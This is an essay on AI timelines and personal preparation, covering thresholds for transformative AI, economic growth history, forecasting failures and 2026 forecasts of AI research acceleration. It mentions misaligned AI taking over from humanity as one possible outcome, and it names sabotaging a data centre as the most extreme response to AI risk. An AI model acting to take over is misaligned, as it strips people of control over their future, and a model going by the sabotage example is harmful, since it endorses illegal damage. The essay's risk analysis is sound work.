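# Could the world change radically within one lifetime, and how much extra action would that justify?

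## What counts as radical change, and what counts as extra action?

A change is radical if it breaks the assumptions behind ordinary life plans. People who train for a profession assume that human labour will still earn a wage in thirty years, and people who pay into a pension assume that they will live a normal length of life and that society will still be there to pay the money back. Many forecasters now see a substantial chance that transformative artificial intelligence (AI), meaning AI that upsets assumptions like these, will arrive within ten to fifty years, which is within the lifetimes of most people now alive.

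Extra action is whatever someone does beyond, or instead of, what they would do if they expected no radical change. It can be minor, such as following AI news more closely, or serious, such as deciding not to have children or breaking the law. How much extra action makes sense, if any, depends on how large the change would be, what kind of world would follow, when it might come, and whether the action would help.

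### How large a change counts

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, sets the threshold at the point where AI causes civilisation-scale changes. This could mean that misaligned AI, which pursues goals at odds with human ones, has taken over from humanity, that AI has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord chose this threshold with planning in mind, because people mostly want their plans to produce results before it is crossed, and plans that mature afterwards will probably be seriously disrupted.

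The examples differ in how easily people would notice them. Anyone could see that half the population had permanently lost its work. A doubled rate of progress would fit twenty years of technical change into ten, and people would notice it with some delay. The takeover example concerns what AI could do, so the world might pass that point while everyone still went to work as usual. Ord's own dates are for AI that could take over and is also doubling the rate of progress. He leaves unemployment out, so his dates are not a forecast of when jobs will vanish.

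Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Open Philanthropy, sets a higher bar in *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*. He counts change as radical when "humans as we know them are no longer the main force in world events". The end of civilisation would meet this test, as would a population of digital people (conscious beings who exist as software and can copy themselves) or AI systems that spread across the galaxy pursuing their own objectives. If half of all people lost their jobs but people still governed, that would meet Ord's standard but not Karnofsky's. Karnofsky does not assume that the first kind of change leads to the second, but he gives at least even odds that humans will lose their central place this century if it brings AI that can automate scientific and technological advance.

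Other writers use "transformative" for much smaller changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, collected four definitions of transformative AI and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. They proposed three levels instead, all involving practically irreversible change, which no group could undo however much will, knowledge and resources it had. Narrowly transformative AI would change one domain this way, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would match the agricultural or industrial revolution.

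Ord's and Karnofsky's thresholds belong on the highest of these levels. The label can mislead readers of forecasts, because a person could live through a change as large as electrification and still have their career, pension and family plans mostly hold up.

None of these lines is sharp. Ord compares crossing them to hiking up a mountain into cloud. The haze thickens so gradually that the hikers cannot say when they entered the cloud, yet it was sensible to plan for poor visibility and bring a rope. The concept becomes less useful as the line gets closer. Ord says we are already near it, since it is now debatable whether present systems count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the general abilities of a person.

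### Four outcomes

A threshold specifies only how large a change is, not what life is like afterwards, so someone deciding what to do needs to consider four outcomes separately.

AI may not change the world much. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, describes two ways this could happen. Developers could run out of training data and ways to improve their systems, or regulation and other barriers could keep AI out of much of the economy. People would have powerful language models and better search, but the world would otherwise stay basically the same. Ordinary planning for the future would keep its full value, which is one reason a person who expects radical change might still save for retirement.

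AI may instead bring great abundance. Karnofsky's summary of his "most important century" series includes a civilisation without disease, material poverty or non-consensual violence. In such a world, a private stockpile would add little to what everyone already has. But abundance might not reach everyone. Karnofsky notes that the same technology could entrench some people's absolute power over others, and Mowshowitz allows for worlds in which starting out with capital matters a great deal.

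Private preparation helps most when disruption is severe but survivable. Ben Norman (2026), in *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, calls these cases the "messy middle" and names AI-enabled pandemics and cyberattacks as prime candidates. He adds that the transition could be hard even if the eventual outcome is good.

The last outcome is human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. Norman doubts that even the most luxurious bunker would help anyone if misaligned AI tried to bring this about. Useful action therefore has to aim at prevention.

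A single figure for "the chance of radical change" therefore leaves out most of what a person needs to know. Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts that chance at 60% in their lifetime, made up of 30 points for abundance, 15 for survivable disruption and 15 for extinction or loss of control. Stored food and water would help in the 15% of cases where shops close but people survive. Savings for old age would help mainly in the 40% without radical change, and perhaps in some of the others, but neither precaution would do anything to prevent extinction.

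### How to read a timeline

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives. It assigns probabilities to all possible dates, however distant, and these add up to 100%. The median is the date with half of the probability before it and half after. The 80% interval leaves out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth of the probability, so there is a one in five chance that the true date lies outside it.

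Ord puts his median at 2038 and his 80% interval at 3 to 100 years, with about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years. Counted from the essay's date, March 2026, his distribution passes through these points:

| By about | Chance that transformative AI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2029 | 10% |
| 2031 | 20% |
| 2038 | 50% |
| 2126 | 90% |

The distribution is lopsided, with nine years between the 10% point and the median and nearly ninety between the median and the 90% point. A thirty-year-old who lives another fifty years would reach 2076, between the last two rows. By Ord's numbers, she has a better than even chance of seeing transformative AI and at least a 10% chance of never seeing it.

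"It could happen in five years" and "it will probably take more than ten" are both true on this distribution. The chance of it happening within five years is one in five, which is a real possibility. The chance of it taking more than ten is above one half, because the median falls after 2036, ten years from the essay. Ord suspects that much of the disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same curve. Those who worry about AI focus on the early years because so much would be at stake in them, while more conservative voices focus on the later years because they are likelier.

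The single most likely year is also a poor summary of a forecast. Ord cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then.

A few years without transformative AI would not refute a broad forecast either. If 2031 came without it, and without any other relevant news, the 20 percentage points assigned to earlier years would drop out. Of the remaining 80 points, 30 lie between 2031 and 2038, so the chance of arrival by 2038 would fall from 50% to 30/80, or 37.5%. The median would move later simply because time had passed. Ord remarks, however, that most people treat a named year as the moment when they may start complaining if it hasn't arrived.

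### A ladder of extra action

Extra actions can be ordered, roughly, from small and reversible to demanding and permanent. The least demanding is paying attention. In *Call to Vigilance*, Karnofsky asks readers to learn more about AI and AI policy, and warns them against rushing to "do something" and then moving on. Next is modest preparation, such as Norman's proposal to spend about a week and a few hundred pounds on becoming more resilient.

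A person can also make small changes to existing plans. John-Clark Levin gives the example of time with elderly relatives in *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*. Someone who expected medicine to let them live in good health to 200, but to advance too late for people now in their eighties and nineties, would probably see more of their grandparents and postpone a trip to the Andes.

Changing career is a bigger sacrifice. A biologist who retrains for AI policy may need years before the move proves worthwhile, and she may not regain her old standing if she returns. Giving up something irreplaceable is a bigger sacrifice still. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Anna Salamon (2022) describes people who shelve their romantic and reproductive goals because they think the risk from AI requires it, a practice she opposes. The most extreme step is breaking the law, for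 example by sabotaging a data centre to slow AI development.

Extreme action is extra action that requires a large sacrifice and is hard to reverse, or that breaks ordinary moral or legal limits. It includes the top two rungs of the ladder and perhaps the most drastic career moves. The order of the rungs is only approximate. For example, a protester who blocks a road and pays a fine loses less than a 38-year-old woman who delays having children for a decade.

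Action counts as extra only if someone takes it because they expect radical change and would have no reason to take it otherwise. A household on a flood plain, for example, has reason to store water in any case. When asked about "no regrets" steps, Mowshowitz could not think of any beyond those a person should have taken anyway.

People take extra action either to come through a change in better shape themselves or to influence the outcome for everyone. Stored food, for example, protects a household during a cyberattack but does nothing to prevent one. Work on AI safety may slightly lower a risk that everyone shares, without preparing the worker's own household for a disruption.

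A person who acts for their own sake can gain at most what they and those close to them stand to lose. When someone acts to influence the outcome, the stakes include what everyone else could lose, but one person changes the odds very little and may make them worse. Mowshowitz thinks that people who go to work in AI to help will, by default, make the systems more capable and so add to the danger.

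David Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, puts influence first, arguing that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. He is right about extinction, but that is no reason to go without a torch and some bottled water, which are useful in outcomes short of extinction and cost too little to compete with prevention.

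### Two errors and an inference

People over-react when they give up more than they can justify by the probability of change and the good their action would do. They under-react when they fail to take steps that were worth taking given what they could know at the time. Mowshowitz sees both among people who worry about AI. Many keep the information separate from the rest of their thinking and live as if the risk did not exist, while others "dramatically overreact". He thinks few get the balance right, even by the standard of their own beliefs.

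Ord illustrates under-reaction with a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as before because the experts also think it could plausibly stay quiet. Ord argues that waiting for certainty about AI is no better, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events have begun, when only the crudest responses remain.

In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise worries about preparing her children too little for radical change, and also about preparing them too much. She compares herself to someone in 1750 raising good blacksmiths and shoemakers as the factory approaches. But she grants that it would have been premature to stop teaching those trades in 1750, because the factory took a long time to displace them. A person can therefore be right that a change is coming and still over-react by acting too early.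 Wise also remembers the many groups who wrongly expected the world to end, and does not want to be a "crackpot" whose children are unready for a fairly normal future.

The outcome does not settle whether someone made either error. Robert Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, reports Ord's view that someone who spends years on a project may feel like a "chump" if AI then makes it obsolete, but may still have chosen well. Likewise, a household that insures against fire has not over-reacted just because its house is still standing.

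Much of the pressure to over-react comes from inferring that an extreme change calls for an extreme response. Various people told Salamon that they had put parts of normal life on hold because AI was an "emergency". She replied that the right response largely depends on how long the emergency will last and how well anyone understands the remedy. Skipping sleep may help someone who has five hours to solve a problem, but it will harm someone who has a year. When nobody has an accurate understanding of the solution, she expects health, skills and friendships to be worth more than whatever people gain by neglecting them. Salamon considered AI a problem of this kind, with the period of highest risk anywhere from a couple of years to more than thirty years away. She presents this partly as personal opinion, but her two questions apply even if one disagrees with her answers.

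The inference also needs a premise about what the response would achieve. An asteroid that nobody could deflect would be as extreme an event as any, but it would give nobody a reason to quit a job to try to deflect it. A smoke alarm is worth buying because it costs very little and may save a house. Some of the people who rate the stakes of AI highest have not concluded from the stakes alone that sacrifice is justified. Karnofsky believed that the coming decades might decide the future of a galaxy-wide civilisation, but he called for vigilance rather than action because he could not tell which of many possible actions would help and which would harm. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours took up his argument in *This could be the most important century* and wrote of its practical implications, "We're not yet sure." Both held back because they did not know what would work, so their reason would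 not apply to anyone who had good evidence that a particular sacrifice would change the outcome.

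## Has the world changed this much within a lifetime before?

For most of history, the economy changed little during a person's life. That stopped being true after about 1820, and average income in rich countries now grows several-fold within a long life. But nobody has yet lived through growth as fast as some forecasters expect from AI, and most people still had work to do after even the fastest changes on record.

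### The growth record

The standard measure is gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which is the value of what an economy produces, divided by its population and corrected for inflation. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated it for the past two thousand years. On his figures, summarised in the OECD Development Centre's *The World Economy*, the world average did not rise in the first millennium and rose by about 50% between 1000 and 1820, or 0.05% a year.

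Bolt and van Zanden, who continue Maddison's work, estimate that the world's average income per person rose from $1,174 in 1820 to $14,700 in 2016, in 2011 prices. It almost doubled in the nineteenth century, doubled again by 1960 and more than doubled again by 2000. A later update, the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), shows an almost fourteen-fold rise between 1820 and 2020. In the United States, income per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1870 and 1.9% since 1950, so 2% is a fair round figure for recent growth in a rich country.

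Over a life of 80 years, growth of 0.1% a year multiplies income by 1.08, a change few people would notice amid good and bad harvests. Growth of 2% multiplies it by 4.9. At 30% a year, a rate found in some models of accelerating growth, income would double in 2.6 years. Ten years at that rate would raise it almost fourteen-fold, as much as income has risen worldwide since 1820.

### Three lifetimes

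Average income does not show whether people could carry out their plans, so it helps to follow particular lives, here alongside Bolt and van Zanden's figures for the country's income per person.

| Born | At birth | Later | Multiple | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1870 | $4,803 | $15,240 (1950) | 3.2 | 1.5% |
| Russia, 1900 | $1,906 | $10,245 (1980) | 5.4 | 2.1% |
| China, 1950 | $799 | $12,569 (2016) | 15.7 | 4.3% |

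The American saw the slowest growth of the three, yet her daily life changed radically. Gordon (2016), in *The end of economic growth*, calls 1870 to 1970 the "special century" because so many of its inventions could happen only once. No American home had electric wiring when she was ten, but by the time she was seventy, nearly every urban home had it, and 94% had water and sewer pipes. The country had 8,000 registered motor vehicles when she turned thirty and 26.8 million when she turned sixty.

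Some plans made in 1870 failed because the economy changed. More than half of American men farmed then, and about a quarter of farmland went to feeding horses, so a boy who planned to breed horses for a living was entering a trade that would decline. But human labour kept its value. Output per hour rose and the working week shortened. Male heads of household in 1870 worked until they were disabled or died, so saving for a long retirement would have seemed odd to them. By 1970 it was normal and sensible. People also had time to adjust. Gordon cites Paul David, who counted almost four decades between Edison's first Manhattan power station in 1882 and the rise in productivity from electric factories.

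The Russian's income grew at almost exactly the rate now considered normal, but she lived through world war, revolution and civil war, as income per person fell from $2,149 in 1910 to $917 in 1920. Bolt and van Zanden grade the region's data for 1920 as only moderate, since it rests partly on indirect evidence. The new government repudiated the old state's debts and nationalised the land, so a careful family could lose everything it had saved.

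The Chinese citizen was born when average income in China was barely above the World Bank's extreme poverty line, $694 a year in the same prices. *Long term economic growth rates* (2026), a reading of the Maddison data, dates the real start of China's growth to the new economic policies of the 1970s and describes the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrialisation drive, as a national catastrophe. The drive ended in mass famine, yet Bolt and van Zanden's ten-year figures show income rising from $799 in 1950 to $1,057 in 1960. She was sixteen when the Cultural Revolution closed the schools and about thirty when the one-child policy upset any plan to rely on several children in old age. After that, her income grew faster than the American's ever had.

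The American lived through change on the scale of electrification, but the assumptions behind ordinary plans mostly held. Those assumptions failed for the other two, though more because of war and politics than technology. People in all three countries could still earn a living by working, so these lives offer no precedent for AI making half the population unemployable.

### Can growth at today's rate continue?

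Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* that growth of a few per cent a year feels normal only because nobody alive remembers anything else. At 2% a year, the economy doubles about every 35 years and would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. He concludes that growth must eventually fade out (stagnation), speed up until it hits physical limits (explosion) or end in disaster (collapse).

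In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky addresses some readers' objection that creativity could go on improving life without using more matter. He had already said that supporting whole civilisations on each atom would itself require a transformation far beyond anything in history, so the distant future will not be business as usual even if the critics are right.

This argument implies very little about the next fifty years, though it is a good one about the next ten thousand. Fifty years of 2% growth would make the economy only 2.7 times as large. If present growth were equally likely to end in any of the next 8,200 years, the chance of its ending in the next fifty would be 0.6%. Karnofsky also cites a calculation based on energy use that puts the limit about 2,500 years away, which would raise the chance to 2%. Growth could end long before it reaches a physical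 limit, but the limit is no reason to expect that. Growth could also slow too gradually to disrupt anyone's plans.

The argument does remove the comfort of assuming that steady growth is the natural state of the world and that only departures from it need explaining. Karnofsky thinks stagnation is not the most likely ending, because growth has accelerated over the long run. His case for this century therefore depends on whether growth will accelerate again.

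### Does growth accelerate in steps?

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) divided two million years of estimated world output into phases of hunting, farming and industry. In his preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it will double every 6.3 years once industry has fully taken over. Each new phase was more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. In a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" such a phase within the next century.

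Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) models continuous acceleration instead of steps. At the core of his model, the growth rate equals *s* × *y*^*B*, where *y* is world output and *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is zero, the growth rate is constant. Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BCE, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46% and the next doubling comes sooner. The doubling times shrink so fast that their sum is finite, which means output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. With random shocks included, the median estimate of that date is 2047.

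Roodman knows that infinite output is physically impossible, so he suggests reading the result as a sign that output may increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that the human system may collapse as it exhausts something it needs. He uses the model to challenge ordinary forecasts but does not claim that it should replace them.

A feedback loop could plausibly explain the acceleration. According to Karnofsky's summary on Cold Takes, more resources fed more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. The loop broke when greater wealth stopped leading families to have more children. AI that could do research would restore it, since resources could then buy more AI researchers directly.

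But growth at the frontier has not accelerated for a long time. Roodman himself puts American growth per person at a remarkably steady 1.7% a year since 1820. Gordon reports that growth in American total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, has been barely a third as fast since 1970 as it was from 1920 to 1970. He expects worse ahead, forecasting that median disposable income per person will grow by 0.3% a year from 2015 to 2040, compared with 2.25% from 1920 to 1970 (reported in Modica 2017, *Productivity and progress*).

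Weighting countries by the size of their economies, Bolt and van Zanden find that world growth peaked at 3.1% a year in the 1960s. When they weight by population instead, the fastest decade is 2000 to 2010, at 4.2%, because populous poor countries were growing quickly. Much of that growth was catching up with richer countries, which cannot continue once they have caught up.

Both models also do badly on the recent past. In Hanson's model, the industrial phase was due to overtake the older economy in about 2020, with the doubling time falling from roughly fifteen years towards six. By Roodman's figures, output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Without the shocks and depreciation, Roodman's formula makes the growth rate equal to 1 divided by the product of *B* and the years left before the explosion. With 28 years left in 2019, that gives 6.5% a year, but actual growth since 2000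 had averaged about 3.7%.

*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* offers a way to reconcile the long acceleration in growth with its recent steadiness. The post favours models in which new ideas become harder to find, so a growing population is needed just to keep growth steady. Under these models, it is unsurprising that growth has not risen since 1880, but it would accelerate if higher output again led to more people doing research. I find this the most useful reading of the record because it makes the forecast depend on whether AI can take the place of those extra people. If it can, much faster growth is plausible, but we cannot tell from economic history whether or when that will happen.

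The early data are too poor to settle much more. Hanson explains that the economist Brad DeLong derived ancient output from population estimates by assuming a simple link between population growth and income. For the period before 10,000 BCE, DeLong relied on forty-year-old speculation from a single source, which Hanson replaced with newer estimates. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter, evidently Roodman, concedes that "the data are so bad" that we may learn no more from elaborate mathematics than from informal debate.

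### "People have always predicted upheaval and been wrong"

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. There were famines in that decade, but none on that scale. Farmers in Asia and Latin America were already planting new high-yielding wheat and rice, and food production grew faster than population. In South and Southeast Asia, income per person rose by 23% between 1970 and 1980, according to Bolt and van Zanden's figures.

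Mathematical forecasts have failed too. Roodman recounts that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of population data and found that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date is now weeks away, but the curve stopped fitting long ago because birth rates fell. Hanson calls such forecasts "infamous warnings" against taking a model too literally.

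The sceptic infers that present forecasts will fail too. Past failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates and to ask what might interrupt any extrapolated trend. Ehrlich underrated plant breeding, and von Foerster's group did not foresee smaller families. A forecast of explosive growth from AI could fail similarly if, for example, experiments or energy supplies limited progress once machines were doing the thinking.

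But it is hard to estimate how often predictions fail from a few famous failures, because nobody keeps a full list of predictions and some can't be judged yet. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned that the Earth probably could not support the growth of that time to the end of this century. Economists disparaged it, according to UC San Diego's *Outer limits diminishing resources*, but the century has more than seventy years left.

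A more basic problem is that no one survives a total catastrophe to observe it. Anyone who looks back over human history will find that humanity has not gone extinct, whether the risk was low or high, so our survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. How much weaker is disputed, since there would also be more survivors to look back if the risk were low. This argument does not defend Ehrlich's prediction of famine, because billions of people would have lived through that famine and noticed it.

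Some upheavals did happen, often without being predicted. Roodman says that hardly anyone foresaw the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Few Russian families in 1910 can have planned for their country's income to halve. If forecasters predict upheavals that never come and miss those that do, their record shows that they are bad at forecasting, not that upheavals are rare.

Estimating the chance of another upheaval requires counting past ones, and the result depends on whether time is measured in years or in economic growth. Two great accelerations in 10,000 years, or about 125 lifetimes of 80 years, give a rate of 1.6% per lifetime. But the economy now grows as much in a few decades as it once did in millennia, so Hanson counted doublings of output instead of years. In the simpler of his two models, he calculated when the industrial phase would end if it lasted for as many doublings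 as each earlier phase, and got 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. Two of those dates fall within the next fifty years, but four dates are far too few to yield a probability.

A base rate is only a starting point. Roodman cites research by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people forecast better when they combine base rates with the details of the case. To reach even odds, someone who starts at 1.6% would need evidence about sixty times as likely to appear if radical change were coming as if it were not. Someone who starts at 20%, because they give some weight to Hanson's clock, would need evidence only four times as likely.

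## How likely is AI-driven transformation in the next ten to fifty years?

Most recent forecasts put the chance that AI will match or surpass people at nearly all mental work within fifty years above even. They differ much more about the next ten. One group of forecasters expects AI to take over AI research during 2027, while a large panel of experts gives a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms most professionals. The dates differ partly because the two groups disagree about the pace of progress and partly because they are forecasting different things.

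### The newest forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its forecast on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call an AI system a "superhuman AI researcher" once a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of them think such a system will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

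The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts from a panel that includes AI scientists, economists and people from industry and policy. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, gave a slightly earlier date than the experts.

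AI Impacts, a research group, regularly surveys researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. More than a thousand answered its December 2024 survey, which was published in September 2026. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, as Todd (2026) highlights in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

The study in beSpacific's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. They forecast AI's effect on the American economy, so the results cannot be compared directly with predicted arrival dates for AGI. In October 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said he expected AGI within three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects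 AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

| Forecaster | When | Event | Method | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | March 2026 | AI that could take over and is doubling the pace of progress | Personal judgement | 10% by 2029, 50% by 2038, 90% by 2126 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | Models and judgement | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work, without a deliberate slowdown | Models and judgement | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
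| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI as defined above | Survey of experts | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | July 2026 | First general AI system, which must pass set tests | Pooled forecasts of about 1,900 people | Median October 2032 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Survey of AI researchers | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
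| AI Impacts | December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematical problem | Survey of AI researchers | Median about 2054 |
| Economists' study | October 2025–February 2026 | AI's effect on the US economy | Survey of four groups | No arrival date |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Personal judgement | Two to three years |

### How much of the disagreement comes from definitions?

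Forecasts of AI progress can shift by decades depending on how the question is worded. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance of every occupation being fully automated by 2116. A machine that did every task better could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap must come largely from how people read the questions.

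Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel rated AI on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture. They gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, which together imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Evidently many of them think AI could transform the world without meeting the definition of AGI, and people making life plans have more reason to care about the transformation than about the definition.

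The conditions attached to a forecast matter as much as its definitions. The panel's median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't lowers the probability of AGI by 2050 to about 40% and moves the median to the late 2050s. The AI Futures dates apply only if governments and companies don't choose to slow down.

Some definitions of AGI don't capture what people want to know. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the Metaculus question as too strict in one way and too lenient in another. The question requires robotic skill, which lags behind other abilities, so AI might do most office work without qualifying. Yet AI could also pass the tests without being able to carry out long projects or produce new scientific ideas. The site's forecasters also seem to be unusually keen on AI.

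Other forecasts include no definition of what they predict. The investor Nathan Benaich ended his *State of AI Report 2026* with the prediction "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that nobody will be able to mark it right or wrong.

But people who share a definition still disagree. Cybernews, a technology publication, gave 103 researchers one definition of AGI in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% thought AGI already existed and 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, uses the AI Futures Project's definition of a superhuman AI researcher but thinks the chance of one arriving in 2027 is somewhat under 50%. These people differ about how fast AI is improving and what could slow it down.

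### Evidence for a fast change

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Its "80% time horizon" is the length of software task that a model completes four times out of five. In April 2026, the best model's horizon was an hour and a half. In May, METR added a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and measured its horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts had expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

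The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, which would make those tasks six to eight times as long within a year. This measure may not be useful for much longer. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours, at its easier standard of 50% success, are unreliable with its current tasks.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to forecast the arrival of the "automated coder" by tracking how much AI speeds up programmers. An automated coder is AI that a company would keep even if it had to dismiss all its software engineers. A speed-up of 1 means no help, and their simplest model assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that the speed-up was 2 in August 2026, that the excess doubled every five months, and that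 an automated coder would need a speed-up of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. An earlier METR study found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 would delay the automated coder by a year. Keeping Kokotajlo's starting point but doubling every ten months would put the automated coder in early 2030. Halstead's own model gave a 70% chance by January 2030, which he cut to 60% because he thought the model was overconfident.

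The AI Futures group brought its dates forward in November mainly because of what METR found at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were confident that this speedup did not come from faster growth in the computing power Anthropic used to train its models. They tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

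Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find ways to get more out of it. If only the researchers' contribution has accelerated, it must have more than doubled. For example, if both sources used to contribute equally, the researchers' contribution must have tripled.

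Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so research output rises only with the square root of labour. Raising output two- to threefold therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to roughly ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model informally estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive.

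Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, within a year. Whether it compounds depends on whether AI researchers multiply faster than new ideas become harder to find, which the growth record doesn't settle. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the following year.

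Recent forecasting errors also support the faster view. Todd compared predictions made over eighteen months with what happened and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress, superforecasters most of all. Leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. In 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

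The researchers who expected AI to solve a famous open problem in about 2054 seem to have been off by almost thirty years. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, although mathematicians may need years to validate the solution. In late November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

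These errors do not show that every future forecast will be too slow. The *AI 2027* scenario was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%.

### Evidence for a slower change

METR's finding is less certain than the headline suggests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmark scores, and falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included.

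Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work. The staff's twelvefold estimate deserves little weight. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

Anthropic has been more cautious than METR. In August 2026, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That is weaker evidence of a small speedup than it sounds. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. By early November, the company was warning investors that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatic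 acceleration. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was helping.

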